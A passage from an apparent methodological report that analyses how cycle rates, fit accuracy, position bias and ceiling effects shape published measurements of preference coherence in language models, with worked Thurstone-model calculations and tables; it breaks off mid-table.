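| 2 | 15% | 5.4% | 12.6% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 1.6% | 7.2% |
| 8 | 4.0% | 0.4% | 3.8% |

At r = 4, the model picks the option with the lower mean utility in about one choice in thirteen, but only about one triad in sixty is a cycle. Choices can therefore be quite noisy even when the transitivity rate is 98.4%.

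The table also shows where a steady rise in r would look abrupt. Doubling r from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the cycle rate by 3.4 points. The next two doublings lower it by more than 7 points each, the one after that by about 4, and the last by little more than 1. If r doubled at regular intervals as models grew, most of the visible improvement would come between r = 0.5 and r = 2. The curve would then flatten near zero, as if models had become coherent, while r kept rising at the same pace.

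The ratio r also depends on the list of options. Consider a list that ranges from gifts such as kayaks to disasters such as asteroid strikes. If a researcher keeps only the gifts and this halves the spread of mean utilities, an r of 4 becomes 2 and the cycle rate rises from 1.6% to 5.4%, although the model hasn't changed. Cycle rates from studies with different lists are therefore not comparable unless they are corrected for the difference in spread. Adding a few very bad outcomes to a list can easily make any model look more transitive.

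### Single choices and majority choices

The formulas so far describe a single answer for each pair. A researcher who has asked about each pair many times can instead take the option chosen in most trials and look for cycles among these majority choices.

The two methods give very different curves. Suppose each pair gets 20 trials and a coin toss settles ties. When a model's error rate falls from 40% to 20%, the share of triads with cycles falls by a third, from 24% to 16%, if it is measured by single choices. If it is measured by majority choices, it falls by a factor of nearly 100, from 15% to 0.16%.

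More trials make the contrast sharper. With unlimited trials, the majority choice is correct whenever the error rate is below 50%, so the majority cycle rate drops from 25% to 0 as soon as the model favors the true order at all. Under a Thurstone model, no majority cycles would remain at any r above zero. How sudden the change looks depends partly on how many trials the researcher ran, and this is the clearest way a cycle rate can create apparent emergence.

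Majority counts remove noise and leave real contradictions in place. The model that follows a loop with probability 0.95 at each step has a cycle rate of 86% by single choices and almost 100% by majority choices. Single choices are better for estimating the chance that someone who asks a model each of three questions once will get contradictory answers, but majority choices come closer to testing whether the model's underlying tendencies fit a ranking.

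### Counts, coefficients and the number of options

Some studies report the number of cycles they found instead of the share of triads that are cyclic. A set of n options contains n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triads, so the number of triads grows roughly with the cube of n. Ten options make 120 triads, 100 make 161,700, and the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* make 20,708,500. If 2.5% of triads were cyclic, these sets would contain 3, about 4,000 and about 518,000 cycles, so a model with half a million cycles among 500 outcomes could also be reported as 97.5% transitive.

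Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the Method of Paired Comparisons*, proposed a coefficient that corrects for the number of options. They divided the number of cyclic triads, d, by the largest number possible and subtracted the result from 1:

ζ = 1 − 24d / (n³ − n) for odd n, and ζ = 1 − 24d / (n³ − 4n) for even n

A score of 1 means no cycles, and a score of 0 means as many as the set allows. In a complete set of 500 options without ties, at most 25.15% of triads can be cycles, because cycles in some triads force other triads to be consistent. A random chooser, with 25%, almost reaches this maximum, and the transitivity rate of such a set cannot fall below 74.8%.

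The coefficient brings the chance level close to zero only for large sets of options. A random chooser's average score is 3/(n + 1) for odd n and 3/(n + 2) for even n, which is 0.75 for three options, 0.5 for five, 0.25 for ten and 0.006 for 500. A coefficient of 0.5 is therefore clear evidence of a ranking with 500 options but only the chance average with five.

Normalizing the score corrects its misleading starting point but leaves the shape of the curve unchanged, including the slow start. For a large set, ζ is roughly 1 minus four times the cycle rate, a linear rescaling. With a uniform error rate e, ζ is about (1 − 2e)² (the last column of the first table), so it still rises by only 4 points when the error rate falls from 50% to 40%.

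### Scoring whole sets

A stricter method counts a set of options as a success only if every comparison in it is right. Ten options make 45 pairs. If every comparison has the same error rate e and errors are independent, all 45 choices match the true order with probability (1 − e)⁴⁵. This is the same formula as for exact match, with 45 comparisons instead of five tokens. Raising accuracy on single pairs from 90% to 99% therefore raises the score for whole sets from 0.9% to 64%.

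A preference study usually has no true order to check against, so it is more natural to require that the model's preferences within a set contain no cycle. Liu and colleagues (2024) score language models this way in *Aligning with Logic*, on sets whose size the researcher chooses. This requirement is more lenient than matching a true order, because a set still passes if the model swaps two neighbouring items.

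With a uniform error rate, the pass rate has an exact formula. Let q = e/(1 − e), and let N be the number of pairs in a set of k options. A ranking that differs from the true one on m pairs appears with probability (1 − e)^N × q^m. Adding this up over all possible rankings gives

P(no cycle) = (1 − e)^N × 1 × (1 + q) × (1 + q + q²) × … × (1 + q + … + q^(k−1))

| Error rate e | 3 options | 5 options | 10 options |
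|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 12% | 0.00001% |
| 0.4 | 76% | 13% | 0.00004% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 31% | 0.05% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 55% | 2.5% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 94% | 70% |

Each row describes one model. An improvement from e = 0.2 to e = 0.01 looks like a small gain on an already good score when measured on sets of three, but like a new ability when measured on sets of ten. The chance level also falls from 75% for sets of three to about one in ten million for sets of ten. A researcher who compares pass rates for different set sizes, or who calls a low pass rate incoherent without checking the chance level, can therefore draw almost any conclusion from the same choices.

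These figures exaggerate the effect for real models, whose errors fall mostly on close pairs and often only swap neighbours, which creates no cycle. But if the set has to match a reference order exactly, a single swapped pair makes it fail.

### What the published cycle rates measure

*Utility Engineering* reports the best-known result, a fall in cycles with scale, but it is hard to tell which of these definitions it uses. Mazeika and colleagues write that they sampled triads at random from the preference graph (the network of pairs and the model's choices between them), and they refer readers to Appendix C. That appendix contains robustness checks in the preprint and limitations in the conference version. Neither explains whether a cycle means three single choices or three majority choices, or how tied pairs are treated. The chart's caption mentions cycles "in sampled preferences", which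 could refer to sampled answers or sampled pairs.

The published numbers suggest that Mazeika and colleagues counted cycles among single choices rather than majorities of 20 trials. GPT-4o's average confidence of 90.3% corresponds to an r of about 3.2 if the Thurstone model holds. At that r, about 2.4% of triads would be cyclic using single choices and roughly 0.2% using majorities. They report a value equivalent to about 2.5%. The predicted rates are rough because the pairs were not a random sample and confidence measured over 20 trials is slightly too high.

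The random chooser's reported value is equivalent to a cycle rate of 33%, but both single choices and majority choices with ties broken fairly should give 25%. Sampling error probably doesn't explain the difference unless there were few triads, since with 1,000 triads chance would seldom move the rate by more than 3 points. The way the algorithm picked pairs would, if anything, lower the rate, because it favours pairs with similar fitted utilities, such as two options that both lost to a third, and those three options can't form a cycle.

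Two other rules would come close to 33%. The first counts a violation whenever x beats y and y beats z but x only ties with z, which gives a random chooser a rate of 32%. The second divides the number of cyclic triads by the number of transitive triads instead of by all triads, which gives one third. With single choices, the second rule would also give about 2.5% for GPT-4o, so it matches both published figures. But it is a guess based on two numbers, and only the code could confirm it.

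A random chooser's twenty answers on a pair split evenly, producing a tie, 18% of the time. On some pairs, GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders, which always produces a tie. If cycles were counted from majority choices, how ties were handled could therefore noticeably change GPT-4o's cycle rate, and could change the rate by a different amount for a model that doesn't do this.

The measured cycle rate also depends on which triads are counted. Mazeika and colleagues' main procedure covers only about 7% of the possible pairs. If those pairs were selected at random, about 7,700 triads, or one in 2,700, would have answers for all three pairs. But the algorithm preferentially selected pairs with similar utilities, so the triads with complete answers probably contain more close calls than a typical triad. For a model with real preferences, that would raise the measured cycle rate above the rate for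 the full list of outcomes, which would work against the claim that large models are coherent.

If the 2.5% was computed from single choices, ordinary noise around a consistent ranking is enough to explain it. If it was computed from majority choices, it is about ten times what such noise would produce, and GPT-4o's preferences contain contradictions that a better signal-to-noise ratio wouldn't remove.

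## What the accuracy of a fitted utility function responds to

A cycle rate is computed from three options at a time, so it can't directly show whether one ranking accounts for the choices across a whole list. Fit accuracy, which Mazeika and colleagues use for their main chart, comes closer because it measures how well one set of fitted utilities predicts the choices on held-out pairs. But the meaning of a 92% score depends on how noisy the model is, how often the researchers asked each question and which pairs they tested.

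### How choices become an accuracy score

An algorithm chooses which pairs of outcomes the language model compares. It first draws 500 random pairs, so that each of the 500 outcomes appears in two of them, and fits a Thurstone model to the language model's answers. It then adds pairs in batches of 500. Each added pair must be among the 10% with the smallest difference in fitted mean utility and among the 20% whose outcomes have appeared in the fewest comparisons. If too few pairs qualify, the algorithm loosens both limits and, as a last resort, fills the batch with random pairs. It stops at about 9,000 pairs. The language model never compares most of the remaining pairs, so contradictions among them go undetected unless those pairs are in the test set.

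For each chosen pair, the researchers pool twenty answers into one share, which hides any bias toward a position. The fit discards much more information, because it replaces the choice probabilities of all 124,750 possible pairs with the Thurstone model's 1,000 parameters. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the same reduction for the closely related Bradley–Terry model, which uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one and replaces the n(n − 1)/2 probabilities for n options with n − 1 utilities.

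When a language model's choices don't fit the utility model, the fitted utilities can depend on which pairs the researchers asked about, even with unlimited data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model finds the probabilities it can produce that are closest to the actual choice probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The same reasoning applies to a Thurstone model fitted by maximum likelihood. The weights don't matter much if the language model's choices fit one ranking perfectly.

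Next, the researchers convert both the predictions and the observed shares into hard labels, keeping only which option is ahead. A share of 11 out of 20 gets the same label as a share of 20 out of 20. A prediction of 0.51 counts as correct if the observed share is 1.00 and as wrong if it is 0.49. The fitted variances have no direct effect on these labels, because the option with the higher mean always has a predicted probability above one half. Unlike accuracy, log loss would depend on the size of each probability.

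A fitted utility function can therefore be highly accurate even when choices follow odd patterns. Fang and colleagues point out that models based only on utility differences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Under this rule, if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is chosen over C at least as often as A is chosen over B, and at least as often as B is chosen over C. The Thurstone model in *Utility Engineering* needn't satisfy this rule, because each outcome has its own variance. An outcome with very high variance could win close to half its comparisons against any rival, whatever its rank, and hard labels would not reveal this.

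Finally, the researchers count how many held-out pairs have matching labels. A mistake about a kayak and a horse counts as much as a mistake about a kayak and an asteroid strike, although the second would be far stronger evidence against a consistent ranking.

### Accuracy against single choices

The simplest version of the score compares the fitted ranking with a single answer to each test pair. Suppose the fitted ranking is exactly right, mean utilities are normally distributed with standard deviation s, and every option has the same noise σ. The formula below is this report's own calculation, not a published result about language models.

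For a random pair, let D be the difference in mean utility and E the difference in noise. The ranking predicts the answer from the sign of D, while the language model's answer depends on the sign of D + E. The variance of D is 2s² and the variance of E is 2σ², so the correlation between D and D + E is

ρ = s / √(s² + σ²) = r / √(1 + r²)

Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. For this value of ρ, the arcsine equals arctan(r), which gives

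accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(r)/π

The accuracy is 50% at r = 0, 75% at r = 1, and about 92% at r = 4. The ranking is perfect at r = 1 and r = 4, and at r = 0 there is nothing to rank. All the errors come from noise in the language model's answers.

Accuracy changes less abruptly with r than the cycle rate does. When r is small, accuracy rises in proportion to r, while the cycle rate falls only in proportion to r². As r goes from 0.5 to 2, single-choice accuracy makes 41% of its total rise from chance to 100%, and the cycle rate makes 59% of its total fall from chance to zero. A smooth rise in r could therefore produce both the "steady" rise in accuracy and the "sharp" fall in cycles that Mazeika and colleagues report.

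### Why confidence and accuracy rise together

The formula also gives the model's mean confidence. Suppose a model picks the horse over the kayak in 80% of trials, so its confidence on that pair is 80%. A correct ranking predicts the horse, so it matches a single answer 80% of the time. Confidence and accuracy are equal on every pair, so their averages are equal too. This holds for any distribution of utilities, as long as the ranking puts the favoured option first on every pair.

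Accuracy falls below confidence if the ranking puts the less favoured option first on some pairs. It can't exceed confidence, because the best prediction of any single answer is the option the model favours. Accuracy therefore adds evidence about coherence only through the gap between the two. The cyclic model from the earlier sections follows its loop with probability 0.95 at each step, so its mean confidence is 95%. The best possible ranking predicts two of the pairs correctly 95% of the time and the third only 5% of the time, for an average accuracy of 65%.

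Mazeika and colleagues take rising confidence as a sign that preferences are becoming complete, and rising accuracy as a sign that a utility function explains them. But if the ranking was there all along and only the noise shrank, both scores would rise by the same amount. Both increases would then reflect the same change in r, and treating them as independent confirmation would count that change twice. The rise in accuracy does rule out one alternative, because a model that became more decisive while its preferences stayed cyclic would gain confidence without gaining much accuracy.

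The published accuracy and confidence figures don't match exactly. The random chooser's confidence is higher than its accuracy, as expected when confidence comes from only twenty answers. GPT-4o's accuracy, at 92.0%, is higher than its confidence, at 90.3%. This is possible because the researchers compare their predictions with majority answers. If both figures came from single answers to the same large set of pairs, accuracy could not exceed confidence.

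### How repeated answers raise the score

Suppose two models have the same mean utilities for all 500 outcomes, with a spread of 1, and therefore rank the outcomes identically. The first model has noise of 0.25, so r = 4, and the second has noise of 1, so r = 1. If researchers recover both rankings without error, the rankings will correctly predict 92% of the first model's single choices and 75% of the second's. A chart of these scores would show a large difference in coherence even though the models' rankings are the same.

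Suppose the researchers now ask each test question twenty times and use the majority answer as the label, breaking ties with a coin toss. Most of the noise cancels out, and the scores rise to 98% and 91%. With enough answers per pair, both would approach 100%. Neither model has changed, but the noisier one gains 16 points and the other gains 6.

| r | Mean confidence, and accuracy against single choices | Accuracy against majorities of 20 |
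|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 57.8% | 73.0% |
| 0.5 | 64.8% | 83.6% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 91.2% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 95.5% |
| 4 | 92.2% | 97.7% |
| 8 | 96.0% | 98.9% |

Taking the majority of twenty answers has almost the same effect on accuracy as multiplying r by 3.5. An accuracy of 75% therefore implies r = 1 if the labels are single choices, but only about r = 0.28 if they are majorities. On a plot of accuracy against the logarithm of r, using majorities moves the curve to the left and leaves its shape almost unchanged. As r grows from 1 to 8, accuracy rises by 21 points against single choices but by fewer than 8 against majorities. For the same models, a researcher who asks every question twenty times will therefore see coherence rise earlier and then level off, while a researcher who asks each question once will see a long climb.

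The table can also be used to check GPT-4o's score. A confidence of 90.3% corresponds to an r of about 3, after a small correction for measuring confidence over twenty answers. At that r, a perfect ranking should predict about 97% of majority labels, 5 points more than the 92.0% that Mazeika and colleagues report. Errors in the fitted utilities should explain little of this gap, since each outcome appears in about 36 pairs with twenty answers each. Tied pairs may explain much of it, because no ranking can predict a tied pair's label better than chance. The rest could come from preferences that no single ranking fits. A noisy chooser with a consistent ranking should score higher than GPT-4o did, so accuracy provides some information here that confidence alone does not.

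### How the choice of pairs changes the difficulty

Accuracy also depends on how far apart the tested options are. At r = 4, a perfect ranking predicts 92% of single choices on random pairs, but only about 60% on the tenth of pairs with the closest mean utilities. When it predicts the majority of twenty choices instead, the figures are 98% and 78%. A researcher could make the same model look highly coherent or barely coherent by testing it on different pairs from the same list.

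The algorithm in *Utility Engineering* favours pairs of outcomes with similar fitted utilities, because asking about them helps to put them in order. A question about a kayak and an asteroid strike adds little to what the researchers already know. Mazeika and colleagues report that this selection gives higher accuracy than random selection for the same number of questions. But it makes the training pairs much harder than average. The algorithm also picks them from each language model's earlier answers, so the pairs differ for every model and scores on them would not be comparable.

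The source of the test pairs therefore matters. The conference version of *Utility Engineering* says that the researchers always evaluate on randomly sampled, held-out pairs, though the preprint doesn't mention this. Because the test pairs are random, the 92.0% accuracy fairly describes GPT-4o's choices across the whole list. Mazeika and colleagues define average confidence less precisely, as an average over "all edges in the preference graph". If those edges include the pairs the algorithm selected, GPT-4o's confidence was measured on a harder set of questions than its accuracy was. Its r would then be higher than 3, and the 5-point shortfall would be somewhat larger.

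Selecting pairs this way also means that standard results about the precision of the fit don't automatically apply. According to Fang and colleagues, analyses of comparison data commonly assume that the choice of which options to compare is independent of their utilities, but here the algorithm uses estimated utilities to make that choice. The pairs must also link all the options, since otherwise there is no common ranking to estimate. Pukdee and colleagues find that the amount of data needed for a good fit depends on these links and on the size of the differences between compared options. With the same number of questions, the fitted utilities may therefore be less accurate for a weak, noisy model than for a strong one, which would lower the weak model's score further.

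### Why the test pairs must be held out

A utility model can fit its training pairs well even if the preferences behind them are incoherent. Suppose the training pairs are A versus B and B versus C, and the cyclic model from earlier picks A over B and B over C, each with probability 0.95. Utilities that fall in equal steps from A to C fit both results perfectly. They also imply that the cyclic model should almost always pick A over C, but it picks C 95% of the time. Accuracy against majority choices is therefore 100% on the training pairs and 0% on the held-out pair.

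The same thing can happen with a long list. Any 499 pairs that link 500 options without forming a loop will fit some ranking, whatever the answers, because answers can contradict each other only around a loop. As the number of pairs grows, loops appear and a perfect fit becomes harder. A rough calculation suggests that utilities fitted to a random chooser's answers on 1,000 pairs would predict about 75% of the majority labels on those same pairs, and about 58% with 8,965 pairs. On held-out pairs, the result was 50.3%, which is what a random chooser should get. This baseline is a strength of the study because it shows that the procedure doesn't create coherence where there is none.

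Mazeika and colleagues also describe an optional last step that could weaken this separation. For pairs the language model never answered, the program can add "pseudolabels" wherever the utility model's prediction is confident enough, and then fit the utilities again. Pseudolabels are predictions rather than choices, so they add no evidence about the language model's preferences. Testing the utility model on them would mean checking it against its own predictions.

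A single held-out score also has sampling error. If the test set had 1,000 pairs, a true accuracy of 92% would produce scores between about 90% and 94% in most samples, so small differences between neighbouring models on a chart could be due to chance. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a simple method to show this uncertainty. It splits the data at random 50 times, each time fitting a Bradley–Terry model to 90% of the contests and testing it on the other 10%, and calculates confidence intervals from the results.

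### What averaging over both orders does

The results also depend on how the scoring procedure treats models that favour a position. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities with and without averaging over the two orders of the options, and averaging gave markedly higher accuracy on held-out pairs across a wide range of language models. Because averaging turns a constant answer of "A" into a 50–50 result, they take the higher accuracy as evidence that such answers express indifference.

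On a small sample of low-confidence pairs, GPT-4o tended to favour "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, strongly favoured "B". But GPT-4o's choices between a car and different sums of money show that a strong position effect on one pair doesn't mean a model lacks preferences in general.

However, a fixed bias toward one position would produce the same results. Suppose position A adds a constant bonus to the utility of whatever option appears there. The model would then pick "A" in both orders when the difference in utility between two options is smaller than the bonus, and the same option in both orders when the difference is larger. Averaging would also improve the fit, because the bonus helps each option equally often. So the experiment supports averaging as a method, but it doesn't show whether the model is indifferent or has a preference too weak to overcome the bias.

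The distinction is especially important for small models, which Mazeika and colleagues found to have more frequent order effects. If utility is measured in units of the noise in a comparison (the standard deviation of E), a small model that prefers the horse to the kayak by 0.5 units would choose the horse 69% of the time without any bias. With a bonus of 3 units for position A, it would choose the horse 99.98% of the time when the horse is option A and 0.6% of the time when it is option B. The average is 50.3%, and twenty answers, ten in each order, would usually split ten to ten. The model still prefers the horse by 0.5 units, but the averaged choices barely show it.

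Across a whole list, a model with r = 2 and no position bias has a mean confidence of 85%, and a perfect ranking predicts 95.5% of its majority labels. Adding a position bonus of 3 units, with r unchanged, lowers mean confidence to 59%, about what a random chooser gets in the published baseline. About half of all pairs then end in exact ties, and accuracy falls to around 74%. If the bias faded as models grew, mean confidence and accuracy would both rise steeply while the ranking and r stayed the same.

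Position bias can reasonably count as incoherence, since a model whose choice depends on the order of the options is not choosing consistently. But a decline in position bias is different from the emergence of a value system, and researchers can measure the two separately. Fang and colleagues describe extensions of the Bradley–Terry model that include a separate term for home advantage in sports. The same term could represent a model's bias toward the option in position A.

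When the position bias is strong, twenty sampled answers are too few to estimate the preference well, because a model will usually answer "A" ten times out of ten whether its probability of doing so is 99% or 99.98%. For open models, researchers can read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly. In the example, converting the two probabilities back into utility differences gives 3.5 and −2.5, which average to the original preference of 0.5. If small models had well-ordered preferences once researchers removed the bias this way, part of the reported rise in coherence would be a decline in position bias.

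## What happens to the scores near perfect coherence

Fit accuracy, average confidence and the transitivity rate cannot exceed 100%. As models approach that limit, equal improvements produce smaller and smaller changes in the scores, and visible differences between models disappear, which is known as the ceiling effect. The table compares two improvements in accuracy measured against single choices.

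| Change in accuracy | Gain in points | Share of errors removed | r before and after | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 70% | 10 | 25% | 0.32 to 0.73 | 0.44 |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 50% | 16 to 32 | 0.70 |

The values of r come from the arctangent formula for a perfect ranking. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the number of right predictions for each wrong one. The rise from 60% to 70% is ten times as large in percentage points as the rise from 98% to 99%, but the rise to 99% removes a larger share of the errors. Both changes roughly double r.

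Scores can therefore level off while models keep improving. If r doubled three times, from 8 to 64, accuracy would rise from 96.0% to 98.0%, 99.0% and 99.5%, which looks nearly flat on an axis from 50% to 100%. The strongest models can also appear equal when they differ greatly. If two models scored 98% and 99% on separate tests of 1,000 pairs, the difference would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, even though one model made twice as many errors.

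### Comparisons that change with the scale

Suppose accuracy rises with model size from 60% to 70% in one family of models and from 98% to 99% in another. The first family gained more percentage points, the second removed a larger share of its errors, and the two gains were about the same in doublings of r. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one factor, here size, depends on another, here the family. Whether there is an interaction in this example depends on the scale used to measure improvement.

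Psychologists studying memory met the same problem. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) imagined an experiment in which the probability of a correct answer falls further between 5 and 20 seconds in one condition than in another. Whether people forget faster in that condition depends on how the probability of a correct answer relates to the quality of the stored information. Loftus drew four possible curves for that relation. Two preserved the difference in forgetting, one removed it and one reversed it.

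If we know only that a score rises with the underlying quantity, a crossover is the only interaction between two families at two sizes that we can safely infer in that quantity. For example, one family might be less coherent than the other among small models but more coherent among large ones. We can infer more if we know the shape of the curve. Accuracy rises more and more slowly as r increases, and Loftus shows that for such curves, a gap that widens toward high scores must also widen in the underlying quantity. A gap that narrows toward high scores, which is the pattern a ceiling produces, remains ambiguous.

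With three families at three matched sizes, the data can sometimes rule out every rescaling. Loftus takes the test for this, called double cancellation, from measurement theory. Suppose family R at medium size beats family Q at large size, and Q at small size beats family P at medium size. If the effects of family and size were additive on some scale, R at small size would have to beat P at large size. If it doesn't, no change of scale can remove the interaction.

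The problem can also affect scores far from their limits. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) treat ceiling and floor effects as one sign of a deeper problem, the nonlinear relation between a score and what it measures. In their example of a 100 km drive, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but going from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. Equal increases in speed save unequal amounts of time, even though speed has no ceiling in this example. As Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) note in *Buy three but get only two*, two purely additive effects can look like an interaction when the measure is nonlinear. A claim that scaling improves coherence less in strong models than in weak ones therefore needs to specify the scale on which coherence is measured.

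### How ties lower the ceiling

The highest attainable accuracy can be below 100%. Suppose a model is indifferent between the options in 10% of pairs, so the label on each of those pairs is a coin flip. A perfect utility function predicts every label on the other 90% and, on average, half of the labels on the ties, for an expected accuracy of 95%. A score of 94% would then be 98% of the way from chance (50%) to that maximum.

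Leaving out the ties would restore a ceiling of 100%, but researchers can't easily identify them. If a model always answers "A" on ties, its answers always split evenly, so dropping all evenly split pairs raises its ceiling to 100%. If it answers ties at random, its twenty answers split evenly only 18% of the time, and dropping those pairs raises the ceiling to only about 96%.

The ceiling can also move as models grow. If the share of pairs a model rates as equally good rises from 5% to 15% with size, its ceiling falls from 97.5% to 92.5%. Its preferences may be no less coherent, since a consistent ranking can contain ties. If ties instead become rarer with size, the ceiling rises and accuracy improves, even if the model already ranked the untied pairs perfectly.

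GPT-4o's accuracy of 92.0% may partly reflect such a ceiling. If the fitted ranking were otherwise perfect and noise changed none of the majority answers, indifference on 16% of pairs would produce that score. We don't know the true share of ties, but the missing 8 points needn't all be contradictions.

Researchers could let the model answer "no preference" and fit a utility model that allows ties. Fang and colleagues list two such models, one by Rao and Kupper and one by Davidson. But ties allow contradictions that a count of strict cycles misses, such as preferring A to B while being indifferent between A and C and between B and C. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) shows that allowing ties raises the largest possible number of inconsistent triads. With four options, it rises from two to four. A researcher who counted these triads but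 kept Kendall and Babington Smith's original maximum could get a coefficient as low as −1 on a scale meant to start at 0.

### What zero cycles can show

The best possible cycle rate is zero, but a model that produces no cycles in a sample may still produce them at a low rate. If each triad forms a cycle with probability p, then n independent triads contain no cycles with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this 3/n rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who reported operations without complications.

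If 1,000 independent triads contain no cycles, the upper bound on the cycle rate is therefore 0.3%. Under the Thurstone model with normally distributed utilities, r must then be at least about 9.5, but the result sets no upper limit on r. A model with r = 20 would produce no cycles in about half of such samples, and a model with r = 200 would produce none in almost all of them.

Cycles become too rare to count long before errors do. At high values of r, doubling r halves the share of choices that go against the mean utilities (errors) but cuts the cycle rate to a quarter. At r = 16, about 2% of choices are still errors, while only about one triad in 1,000 is a cycle. A chart of cycle rates therefore flattens while accuracy can still visibly improve.

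The bound has to be higher when researchers make the same claim about several models. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, start from a simple correction for M rare events, ln(M/α)/n, where α is the accepted chance of error. With ten models, 1,000 triads each and α = 5%, the bound rises from 0.3% to 0.53%. M must include every model tested, because counting only those that turned out to have no cycles would make the bound too low.

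### Why a million triads are not a million observations

These bounds assume that triads are independent, but triads that share a pair depend on the same answer. Suppose a model ranks 500 options perfectly, except that it reverses its answer on one pair with 100 options ranked between them. That one reversal creates 100 cycles. Cycles are therefore clustered in triads that share a pair, and a sample with no cycles may have missed those triads.

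A formula in *Can LLMs Rank?*, by Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), makes the dependence plain. If option i wins sᵢ comparisons, then

number of cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

The 20.7 million triads among 500 options thus contribute nothing to the count beyond 500 win totals.

With 20 options, there are 1,140 triads but only 190 pairs. If the triads were independent, observing no cycles would put an upper bound of about 0.26% on the cycle rate. But at most 60 triads can be chosen so that no two share a pair, and those 60 alone give a bound of about 5%. The full set probably justifies a tighter bound, but how much tighter depends on how the errors are distributed.

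Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, calculated how much the number of cycles among n options varies when both the options and the answers are random. If every answer is a coin flip, the typical variation grows as n^(3/2), as it would for independent triads. If every pair has the same error rate below one half, it grows as n². If some options tend to appear in more cycles than others, it grows as n^(5/2). In that last case, the uncertainty in the cycle rate shrinks only as 1/√n, as it would for an average of n independent observations, because the number of triads grows as n³. Researchers who want to generalise beyond their list therefore gain more from adding options than from counting more triads on the same list.

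Chatterjee and Bhattacharya also construct confidence intervals for the coefficient of consistency that become reliable as the number of options grows. But any method that estimates uncertainty from the variation among observed cycles has little information to use when no cycles are observed.

### Why logarithms make rare cycles look dramatic

Mazeika and colleagues plot the logarithm of the cycle probability, which spreads out the low rates that an ordinary axis squeezes together but also magnifies the uncertainty in those rates. Suppose one model has 100 cycles in 1,000 independent triads and another has one. The 95% confidence interval is 8.2% to 12.0% for the first model and about 0.003% to 0.56% for the second. The first interval is about seven times as wide as the second on an ordinary axis, but the second is about 14 times as wide as the first on a logarithmic axis.

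A second cycle would move that model's point by 0.3 units, and losing its only cycle would remove the point from the chart, because zero has no logarithm. Researchers must then either omit the model, which removes one of the most coherent models from the trend, or replace zero with a small number. Replacing zero with 0.1% puts the point at −3, while 0.0001% puts it at −6, so an arbitrary choice can produce a large drop at the right-hand end of the chart.

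Bayesian estimates avoid the zero by combining the data with a prior, a distribution representing what researchers believed beforehand. But Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that different priors meant to carry no information can give conflicting answers. After zero cycles in 1,000 triads, a uniform prior gives an average estimate of about 0.1%, while the Jeffreys prior, also common, gives about 0.05%. The difference is tiny on an ordinary axis, but on a logarithmic axis it looks as large as any other halving of the cycle rate.

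### When the estimated utilities grow without limit

Unlike accuracy, r has no ceiling, but near perfect coherence the choices no longer determine it. Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C and A over C in every trial. Any utilities in that order predict the choices, and moving them further apart always improves the fit, because it brings the predicted probability of every observed choice closer to 100%. The estimates therefore grow without limit. Statisticians call this complete separation.

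Fang and colleagues give the condition for the fitted scores in the Bradley–Terry model to stay finite, which Ford proved in 1957. For every way of splitting the options into two groups, some option in each group must beat some option in the other at least once. A perfect ranking fails this condition because nothing ever beats the top option.

Fitting programs still return a number, because they stop when further improvements become too small. If utility is measured in units of the noise in a comparison, a difference of 3 gives twenty identical answers a probability of 97%, and a difference of 5 gives them a probability above 99.99%. Going from 3 to 5 improves the fit only slightly but increases the estimated difference by two thirds, so the reported r depends on the program's stopping rule.

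Fang and colleagues describe two remedies, a penalty on large utilities and a prior. Both give finite estimates, but near perfect coherence the researcher's choice of penalty or prior largely determines them. Suppose one option wins all 20 comparisons with another, and a Bradley–Terry fit subtracts a penalty of λd²/2 from the log-likelihood, where d is the difference in utility. The estimate of d is 2.1 when λ is 1, 3.9 when λ is 0.1 and 5.8 when λ is 0.01.

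A single extreme option can make r large. If an asteroid strike loses every comparison, its estimated utility falls without limit, even if the model contradicts itself about the other 499 options. Suppose those 499 have a spread of 1 and a noise of 1. Then r for the whole list is about 1.1 if the program stops with the asteroid strike 10 units below their average, and about 4.6 if it stops at 100 units below.

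More trials help because rare contrary answers are then more likely to appear. A model that picks the horse over the kayak with probability 0.99 gives the same answer in all of 20 trials 82% of the time, but in all of 300 trials only 5% of the time. The algorithm in *Utility Engineering* also makes separation less likely by asking about close pairs, where each option is likely to win sometimes. Fit accuracy is less vulnerable because it depends only on the order of the utilities, but near perfect coherence it barely distinguishes between models.

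Log-odds have the same problem, because calculating them at 100% requires dividing by zero. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to the counts. A model with a perfect record then gets log-odds of 3.7 after 20 trials and 7.6 after 1,000. A chart of these values would make a model tested on 1,000 trials look far more coherent than one tested on 20, although neither made an error.

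### What a ceiling does to correlations

These distortions also affect correlations between coherence and capability. The table shows six imaginary models with evenly spaced capability scores. The value of r doubles from each model to the next, and the transitivity rates follow from the Thurstone model.

| Capability | r | Transitivity rate | Rounded to a whole percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 87.1% | 87% |
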